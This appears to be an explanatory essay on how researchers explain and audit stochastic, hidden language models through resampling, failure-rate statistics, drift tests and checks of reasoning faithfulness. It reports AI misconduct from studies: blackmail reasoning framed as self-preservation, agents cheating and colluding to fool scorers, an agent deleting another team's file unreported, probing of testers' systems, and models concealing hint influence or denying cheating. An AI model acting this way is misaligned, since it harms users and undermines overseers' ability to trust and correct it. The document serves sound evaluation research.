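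When the model was asked a question about an American actress, its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until it named Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. On a mathematics problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". Such forks were much more common on some tasks than on others. A statistical test detected sharp changes in 63 per cent of answers when the model had to join the last letters of four names, but in none of its answers to simple coin-flipping puzzles.

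Tracing the network at the actress's name could show why "Mia" and "Robin" both had a substantial probability, but not why the rest of the answer depended on which name the model chose, because the later calculations had not yet happened. To learn that, the researchers had to run the model forward many times from each name.

### Resampling from chosen sentences

Reasoning models make this problem worse because they write out their working before they answer, and that working can run to thousands of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the working one sentence at a time. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that an open-weight reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, they had the model write 100 new continuations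 at a temperature of 0.6.

To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the final answers that followed it with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is an answer's share after the replacement and *q* is its share after the original sentence. The divergence is zero when the sentence makes no difference. If the right answer came up half the time after the replacement and 90 per cent of the time after the original, and a single wrong answer made up the rest, the divergence would be about 0.51.

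In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, at four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 of the model's reasoning, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary.

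An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, would have missed this. When Bogdan and colleagues tried it, sentences containing calculations appeared to matter most. Under resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. Once the model has written a plan to convert the number, it will probably do the arithmetic whichever words it uses, so the plan already determines much of the outcome.

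The study was small, and the team chose problems that the model sometimes but not reliably solved, where a single sentence can matter most. A second method supports the findings only modestly. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones, the results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was 0.20.

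### When a deleted idea comes back

After a researcher removes a sentence, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later, which can make an important sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. They called the number of attempts this took the idea's resilience, and measured the idea's effect using continuations in which it never returned.

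They applied this to a test scenario in which a language model runs a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and drew 100 continuations per sentence. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcome, even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the threatening email had more effect.

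This is useful evidence against treating a stated motive as a cause, though it doesn't rule out self-preservation as one. Macar and colleagues note that their method uses only text, so it could miss something a model represents internally but doesn't write. Selection could also influence the result, since continuations in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways.

The team also found that inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning usually had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail. Earlier experiments that relied on handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much written reasoning matters.

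Another experiment studied how a hint influences a model that never mentions it. The researchers told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and collected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each into a new prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly changed many of the random draws that produced the reasoning, so a reader looking for a single dishonest step would probably not find one.

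Resampling also distinguishes sentences that cause an outcome from those that merely precede it. When a model screened job applicants, "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had very little effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the decision. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified had a much larger effect.

### Few steps matter, and they are hard to spot

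All these results are estimated from samples, so they have sampling error. If an answer's true probability is *p*, an estimate from *S* continuations is typically off by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*S*). When *p* is 0.5, the error is about 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 3.5 points with 200. A graph drawn from 30 continuations per token will therefore rise and fall even where the true probability isn't changing.

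In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to find out how much of the movement in the graphs was real. Two small models answered 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations sampled at each point. With that many continuations, the graphs became smooth except at a few sharp forks, and the remaining noise shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts. The team could therefore use fewer continuations and smooth the data between forks. With 5 to 30 continuations per point, smoothing typically improved the estimates as much as collecting three to five times as many samples. It did not help at the largest forks, which are the points researchers most want to measure.

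Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also found that few steps have much effect on the final answer. They sampled 50 continuations at each step of solutions to mathematics problems. For the smallest model they tested, with its reasoning mode off, only about 2 per cent of steps changed the chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, two steps began with doubt about a possible error, but only one changed the chance. It exposed a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

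Other language models could not reliably pick out the important steps by reading. The best model not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. Models trained for it did much better on solutions with wrong answers, but still did poorly on correct ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain a reply just by reading the reasoning above it.

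Du and colleagues also criticise the divergence used in *Thought Anchors*, because it does not show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It can also give a high score to a step that only shifts probability from one wrong answer to another. They instead use the signed change in the probability of the final answer. They acknowledge that a calculation the model always gets right scores zero on this measure, even if the answer could not be correct without it.

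In another test, a misleading hint about an ethical dispute raised the share of replies that agreed with the hint from 37 to 95 per cent. The share containing any important step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The hint had made the final answer almost determinate from the start, so the draws had little effect on it.

Resampling works as well for agents, models that act through software tools. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a program restores the agent's environment to the moment before a chosen action, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue. It also repeats the original action from the same point, as a placebo. Without the placebo, an agent that failed once and then succeeded might seem to have succeeded because of the new action when the difference came from random token sampling. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) likewise warns that one pair of random continuations does not establish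 what an action contributed.

An agent's runs also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes how researchers reran a web-browsing agent after removing the first action it had chosen. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28 per cent of the time, and the two runs were already on quite different pages. Soon the runs had no matching point at which the researchers could sensibly swap internal activity between them.

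### Holding the words fixed

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that resampling takes a lot of compute and is not very local, since it rewrites everything after the chosen sentence. One alternative is to keep the text the same and look only at the probabilities. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues ran a finished reply through a model after two different prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. Since this involves no sampling, any difference comes from the prompt.

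Researchers gave two open-weight models accounts of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the first model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent and the second's from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent. The second model acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 of 500 replies.

To find where the influence travelled, the researchers trained a small add-on that edits the model's activity halfway through the network, so that the probabilities after one prompt match those after the other. The edits that mattered most were often at the words of the question and at line breaks, indents and punctuation, rather than at the words that made the argument. They then tested this by copying activity between runs of the model without the add-on.

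For the model that lost more accuracy, the add-on removed just under half of the average difference in probabilities, leaving much of the influence unexplained. The method also describes only the reply it holds fixed. It can show that a suggestion made the word "guilt" less likely at a certain point, but researchers still need resampling to find out how the reply would have continued if the model had drawn a different word.

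### Whether an improbable answer has an explanation

Suppose the three-token model draws its last token, which had a probability of 0.09, and therefore gives a wrong answer. The user asks why. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such questions have answers.

Carl Hempel held that a scientific explanation is an argument showing that the event was to be expected. As Mattioli and colleagues describe it, Hempel's inductive-statistical model covers cases where the laws give only probabilities. The argument must give the event a probability as close to 1 as possible and must be based on all the relevant knowledge available. By this standard, the user's wrong answer has no explanation, because the argument leads us to expect a different token.

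Salmon (1971) replied that explanation requires statistical relevance, not high probability. A person who takes vitamin C for a cold will very probably recover within a week, but the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery if people recover as quickly without it. To explain an event, he argued, we should list the facts that change its probability, dividing the cases by each one until no further fact makes a difference. The event's probability may still be low after all these facts are included.

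This works quite well for the wrong answer. The relevant facts are the weights, the text so far and the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the last token would have had a probability of 0.016, so raising the temperature to 1 made the error more than five times as likely. Knowing this helps the developer decide what to change.

The obvious difficulty is that the same facts would have been true if the model had drawn the leading token. On Salmon's account, whatever explains an outcome would also have explained its absence, and *Probabilities* (2022) lists this among the account's paradoxical consequences. In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) accepts most of the criticisms of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make what it explains probable. Salmon later described Mellor's view as a modal one, on which explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. If the world is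 not deterministic, that view leaves some events with no explanation even in principle.

Scientists accept theories that give low probabilities. *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2022) argues that biologists favoured certain theories because the probabilities were correct, not because they were high. An explanation of a language model's output can meet the same standard. If the model's computed probability for an answer is 0.09 and the answer appears in about 9 per cent of draws, the explanation is correct, even if each occurrence is surprising.

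Making the user's question more specific resolves much of the dispute. The weights and settings explain why the wrong answer was possible and how often to expect it, but not why this user got it when the next user, with the same prompt, did not. Railton (1978) notes that a world without determinism can still have laws, some of them probabilistic. We can derive an event's probability from such a law and report that the event happened, and there may be nothing more to add.

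Totals are easier to explain than single cases. If a certain bad reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance and the company handles a million independent conversations, about a thousand users will get it. The chance that the number falls between 900 and 1,100 is above 99 per cent, which should meet Hempel's requirement that a statistical explanation make the outcome highly probable. Although each user was unlikely to get the bad reply, a developer who sees a thousand complaints should not attribute the total to bad luck.

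### Recording the seed

Xin and colleagues showed that a company can reproduce a sampled answer exactly if it records the seed and fixes the arithmetic. Hempel required an explanation to use all relevant knowledge, which then seems to include the seed. Once the explanation includes the seed, the answer's probability becomes 1. On this view, the model was never indeterminate, and its improbable answer can be explained as well as any other answer.

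The first part of this is right, as long as the new description includes the seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) counts an agent's streams of random numbers as part of the state at each step. By replaying these streams, an engineer can reproduce a rare failure at will, inspect the network's activity at each token, and check that nobody altered the reply afterwards. A physicist can also record the times of the clicks, but that record is only a copy of the output, not an earlier fact that produced it.

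But knowing the seed helps reproduce an output more than it helps explain it. Suppose the random number was 0.95, which fell in the last token's range. That fully explains how the program reached that token, but the number has nothing to do with the question, the answer or anything the model learned. With another prompt, the same 0.95 could lead to a correct reply. Recovering the generator was informative for the cryptographic seeds because people wanted to know whether somebody had chosen the numbers, but someone asking about a wrong answer usually wants to know what made it likely.

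The seed also seems to let us explain what would have happened to this reply under other settings. With the random number still at 0.95, a temperature of 0.5 would have selected the middle token, whose range would then run from 0.87 to 0.98. So the user could learn that a lower temperature would have prevented this error.

However, that conclusion depends on the order in which the program lists the tokens. Suppose it lists the leading token, then the last one, then the middle one. At a temperature of 1, the last token now comes up when the random number is between 0.67 and 0.76. At 0.5, every number in that range selects the leading token, whereas under the original order the user would have received the middle one. Each token has the same probability under both orders, and nothing the model learned is a reason to prefer either.

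Fixing a seed can also mislead a tester. If a prompt produces the wrong token 9 per cent of the time, a test will miss the error with about 91 per cent of seeds, however often the tester repeats it, because each repetition gives the same draw. The tester has to vary the seed to find out how common the error is.

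## Explaining models that are hidden and indeterminate

A customer of a commercial chatbot usually cannot set the seed but can vary it by asking the same question again, because the service normally draws new random numbers for every reply. The customer has less control over everything else. The weights and the system prompt are hidden, the program may add notes from earlier conversations, and an update can replace the model overnight. An agent's behavior also depends on the websites, files and other agents it comes across.

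People dealt with hidden and indeterminate systems long before computers. Nobody can read a friend's mind, and a friend who agrees to a favour this week may refuse the same one next week. Traders cannot see one another's plans. Employers seldom say why they rejected an applicant, and two managers in the same firm might decide differently about the same CV.

Researchers can still learn a good deal from outside. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. CVs with names common among white Americans got a call back about 9.7 per cent of the time, and those with names common among black Americans about 6.5 per cent. Any single rejection could have had many causes, but the gap between the two rates showed that the name mattered.

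The same strategy suits chatbots and agents. A tester runs repeated trials, records how often each outcome occurs, and looks for what changes the rate. Some of the variation may come from hidden state rather than chance, but the rate is useful either way. Chatbots are easier to study this way than people or markets because a chatbot with its memory feature off starts each conversation afresh. A person remembers being asked before, and a day's trading can't be rerun. However, a commercial model can change overnight, which a person's character rarely does.

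### How many trials are enough

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its chatbot ever promises a refund that the shop does not give. Staff ask for one in 300 separate conversations, and the chatbot never promises it. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 0.049, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

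If the chatbot made false promises in 0.5 per cent of conversations, it would still pass the test about 22 per cent of the time, so a pass does not rule out that rate. For a shop with a million such conversations a year, that rate would mean 5,000 false promises.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| **30** | 9.5% |
| **300** | 1.0% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |
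| **30,000** | 0.01% |

If there are more than a few dozen runs and none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conversations the shop cares about. Suppose the chatbot always fails on 5 per cent of the ways customers phrase the request, and never on the rest. Staff who try ten phrasings 30 times each have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure, because repeating a phrasing gives the same result. If they try 300 different phrasings once each, the chance of missing the fault is about one in five million.

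Repeats can also fail to be independent for technical reasons. A service that stores replies and reuses them for similar questions may return the same draw 300 times. Agents can also affect one another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Counting them as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overstate how much the test had measured.

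Comparing two rates takes more runs than people often expect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks whether a rise in a model's rate of bad answers from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent is real. With 1,000 independent runs before and 1,000 after, the counts would be 4 failures and 9. If the underlying rate had not changed, 13 failures would split at least that unevenly about 27 per cent of the time. With 10,000 runs each, the counts would be 40 and 90, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

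### Cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of such rates. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Faisal reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

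These rates are good evidence that the models differ greatly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same scenarios, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap between them. The ranking near the top is much less certain, because each variant of a scenario ran only five times and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

An average can also hide what needs explaining. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 per cent. So does a model that cheats in one run in 25 everywhere. The first probably has a specific fault that a tester could find by varying that scenario, while the second has a weak general tendency. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps a reader tell these apart, but it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and outsiders therefore cannot check whether the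 scenarios resemble their own work. (Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.)

The rates do not explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so often. Its training may have rewarded cheating, or the model may misread which shortcuts the task allows. The rates also do not show that it would cheat in 62.8 per cent of a company's own tasks.

A model's measured cheating rate depends on the test and on how cheating is detected. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, describes using an automated monitor to check models' reasoning and actions in cybersecurity tasks. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 14.1 per cent of the time. AISI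 treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. If it caught four cheats in five, the true figure for GPT-5.4 would be 17.6 per cent. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its counts reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

Counting cheats also gives trivial and serious ones the same weight. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. In a table of rates, this counts the same as searching the web for the answer.

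### Finding what shifts a rate

Suppose the shop notices that its chatbot makes more mistakes in the evening. The servers may be busier then, or evening customers may ask harder questions. Sending the same questions at both times would distinguish these explanations, because only the time would differ. For an agent, the tester can change its instructions, tools or earlier inputs, and keep the rest the same.

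In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the third also listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the first prompt to 8.5 per cent under the third. The form of cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test.

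The warnings seemed to increase cheating in four models, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall drop. The study examined 1,518 runs, one for each combination of model, task and prompt. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one or two extra cheats could be luck.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what agents had seen their teammates do. The 17 experiments used six models and 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select only the results that fit a theory. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

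Vaid tested whether the agents cheated only because they inferred that the task allowed it, keeping the cheat the same and changing only its label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Permission therefore explains only part of the behaviour. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

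### Whether the service has changed

All these rates describe a model at the time of the test. A customer who relies on them later needs to know whether the company has changed anything since.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this problem widely known and prompted headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting stupider. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one task, deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

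The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the test because every number in the study's original set was prime, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so a change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in ability. The decline disappeared on a set of 500 composite numbers.

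The figures above come from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June model called 98.7 per cent of them composite, which explains its score near 50 per cent. Always giving the same answer would score 50 per cent on this set, so the March model, which scored 84 per cent, was doing something better. When asked to reason step by step, the March model wrote 638 characters on average and usually worked through the divisions. Without that instruction, it scored only 59.6 per cent. The June model did not follow the instruction and wrote about four characters.

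GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but this does not show that it had lost an ability. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that a model may have a capability that a particular prompt does not bring out. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it. James Zou, a co-author of the study, largely agreed, saying in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The change was still a problem for businesses whose software depended on the old behaviour.

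A test of accuracy on one task can miss changes elsewhere. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares whole replies. The tester collects one sample of replies from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model, and another from the service, using the same prompts and settings. The tester then checks whether both samples could have come from the same probability distribution.

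One-word replies are enough to show the method. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two from the service match with probability 0.50, and so do one from each. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third:

0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

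The result would be zero for two identical sources. For longer replies, the test counts the positions where two texts have the same token or character.

Small samples from identical sources seldom give a figure of exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a figure chance could produce. The tester can pool the two samples, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the figure, repeating this many times. If the real grouping gives a larger figure than 95 per cent of the random ones, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

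In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by reducing the precision of their weights, adding a hidden statistical mark to their text, or training them further. With an average of ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test typically detected the change 77.4 per cent of the time. It even detected further training on computer code from how a model continued Wikipedia passages.

They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would alter replies. Percy Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. According to the paper, however, the company did not know of the work until publication.

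The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause or show that it does harm. It can also miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one service is equally likely to reply "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe", and another is equally likely to reply "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe". At each position, each word is equally common in both services, so the version that compares position by position gives zero however many replies the tester collects. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models. It found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different replies from the official ones. It also warned that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

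Regular testing also produces false alarms. A customer who runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Requiring stronger evidence each month reduces that chance but makes small changes harder to detect.

### Measuring the noise first

Kaplan's method first compares two samples from the same unchanged model. These should differ only by noise, and the tester uses the size of that noise to decide which later differences to take seriously. Kaplan then changes the model by known amounts to learn what the test can detect. When the test finds no change, the report must state how large a change the test could have missed.

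Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they sought extra resources, accepted human control and refused harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, both the answers and the internal activity changed steadily as the harmful share grew. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, the internal activity changed in the same way, but the answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. When Kaplan turned the reasoning off, its answers changed steadily too.

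A company could therefore test such a model with its reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and later expose the problem by shortening the reasoning to save money. Testing the model with shorter reasoning doesn't require access to its weights, but testers have to think of doing it. The internal readings gave Kaplan a reason to run that test. Kaplan had deliberately altered these small models, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

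Unannounced changes still occur. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Asking the model why

Customers could avoid this trouble by asking the model to explain its own behaviour, if the explanations were reliable. They usually sound sensible, but Kaplan argues that a model's description of its own drift cannot be reliable, because the weights that produce the description are the same weights that have changed.

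People are not always good at explaining their own choices either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

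Researchers test language models similarly, using hints like the professor's opinion in Macar and colleagues' experiment. When a hint changes the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases. The score is 25 per cent, because the 60 unchanged answers do not count.

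Early results were encouraging. In January 2025, Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the influence of a hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Anthropic researchers ran a harder version the same year, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed the hint. In another experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

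Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rates at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. The simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a customer who sees only the answer does not learn of the hint.

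These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model may also switch to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, since its replies can vary even at a temperature of zero. Still, the experiments show that a reply's failure to mention the hint is poor evidence that the hint had no effect.

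The problem persists in newer models. When AISI asked models that had tried to cheat whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably admit it, and they called the action wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

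A model's own account is still useful as a source of hypotheses. If a chatbot attributes a refusal to the word "knife", the customer can replace the word and ask again 50 times. If the refusal rate stays the same, the word was probably not the reason.

### Whether a rate explains anything

A natural objection is that all this is prediction rather than explanation. Someone who knows that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 62.8 per cent of runs can expect more cheating without understanding it, just as someone can know how often it rains in Glasgow without understanding rain.

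The objection is right about a rate on its own, but a controlled experiment also establishes what makes the rate go up or down. Medicine has long accepted this as knowledge of causes. In 1948 the British Medical Research Council reported a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The trial randomly assigned patients to bed rest alone or bed rest and streptomycin. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given bed rest alone. Doctors did not yet know how streptomycin acted on the bacteria, but they had good reason to conclude that it had kept patients alive. Similarly, the stocking experiment in psychology identified a cause that the shoppers themselves denied, without any knowledge of their brains.

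We can even learn something about individual cases from an experiment. In Vaid's test with a new problem, about 70 of every 100 agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 of every 100 that had not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at most 32 of those 70 would have cheated anyway. Seeing the cheat therefore made the difference for at least 38 of the 70 (54 per cent), though we cannot tell which 38.

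Someone deciding whether to let agents read one another's work can act on this explanation. A developer who wants to remove the tendency needs to know more, such as what in the training produced it and which internal parts are responsible for it. Explanations from outside can also fail when conditions change, and an experimenter can test a new condition only after thinking of it. Streptomycin's benefit faded as bacteria became resistant, and doctors had to study the bacteria to understand why. Kaplan's reasoning model behaved well until someone changed a setting.

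### What a company could disclose

Companies can make this work easier without publishing everything. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison complained about the lack of release notes for ChatGPT. Willison (2023) asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months. Release notes would tell customers when to repeat their tests. Some disclosures go further and move the model into another kind:

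| What the company provides | What an outsider can then do | Kind of black box for that outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **A dated version that stays fixed** | Combine trials from different weeks | Still hidden and indeterminate |
| **Logs of instructions, memory and tool results** | Separate trials that differed in these from trials that differed only by chance | Usually still hidden and indeterminate |
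| **A fixed version, full control of its inputs and seed, and repeatable arithmetic** | Replay a reply, change one thing and compare | Hidden and determinate |
| **Weights and sampling settings** | Calculate probabilities and trace how the model reached them | Readable and indeterminate |
| **All of these, with seeds for past replies** | Reproduce an old reply and inspect the model at each token | Readable and determinate |

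Without a fixed version, the other disclosures soon go out of date, though fixing the version does not make replies repeatable. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI offered them separately. Kaplan would also have testers report the reasoning setting.

If a simple system does not sample its outputs, logs alone may be enough to move it into a different category, as with the chatbot that offered discounts only on weekdays. If the system does sample, the logs account for some of the variation and the rest is due to chance.

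Publishing the seed behind an old reply does little for a customer who cannot run the model. The company would also have to offer a replay service that accepts an input and the old seed and runs the same version of the model again. The customer could then change one sentence of the input while keeping the same random draws, and the company would not have to reveal the weights.

Customers also need a way to check that a company is doing what it says. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a specific model produced a given output, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image network. Gao and colleagues' own statistical test cost less than a dollar per audit. A customer who has been promised a fixed version can save a few hundred replies on the first day and compare them with new replies to the same prompts whenever the service seems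 different.
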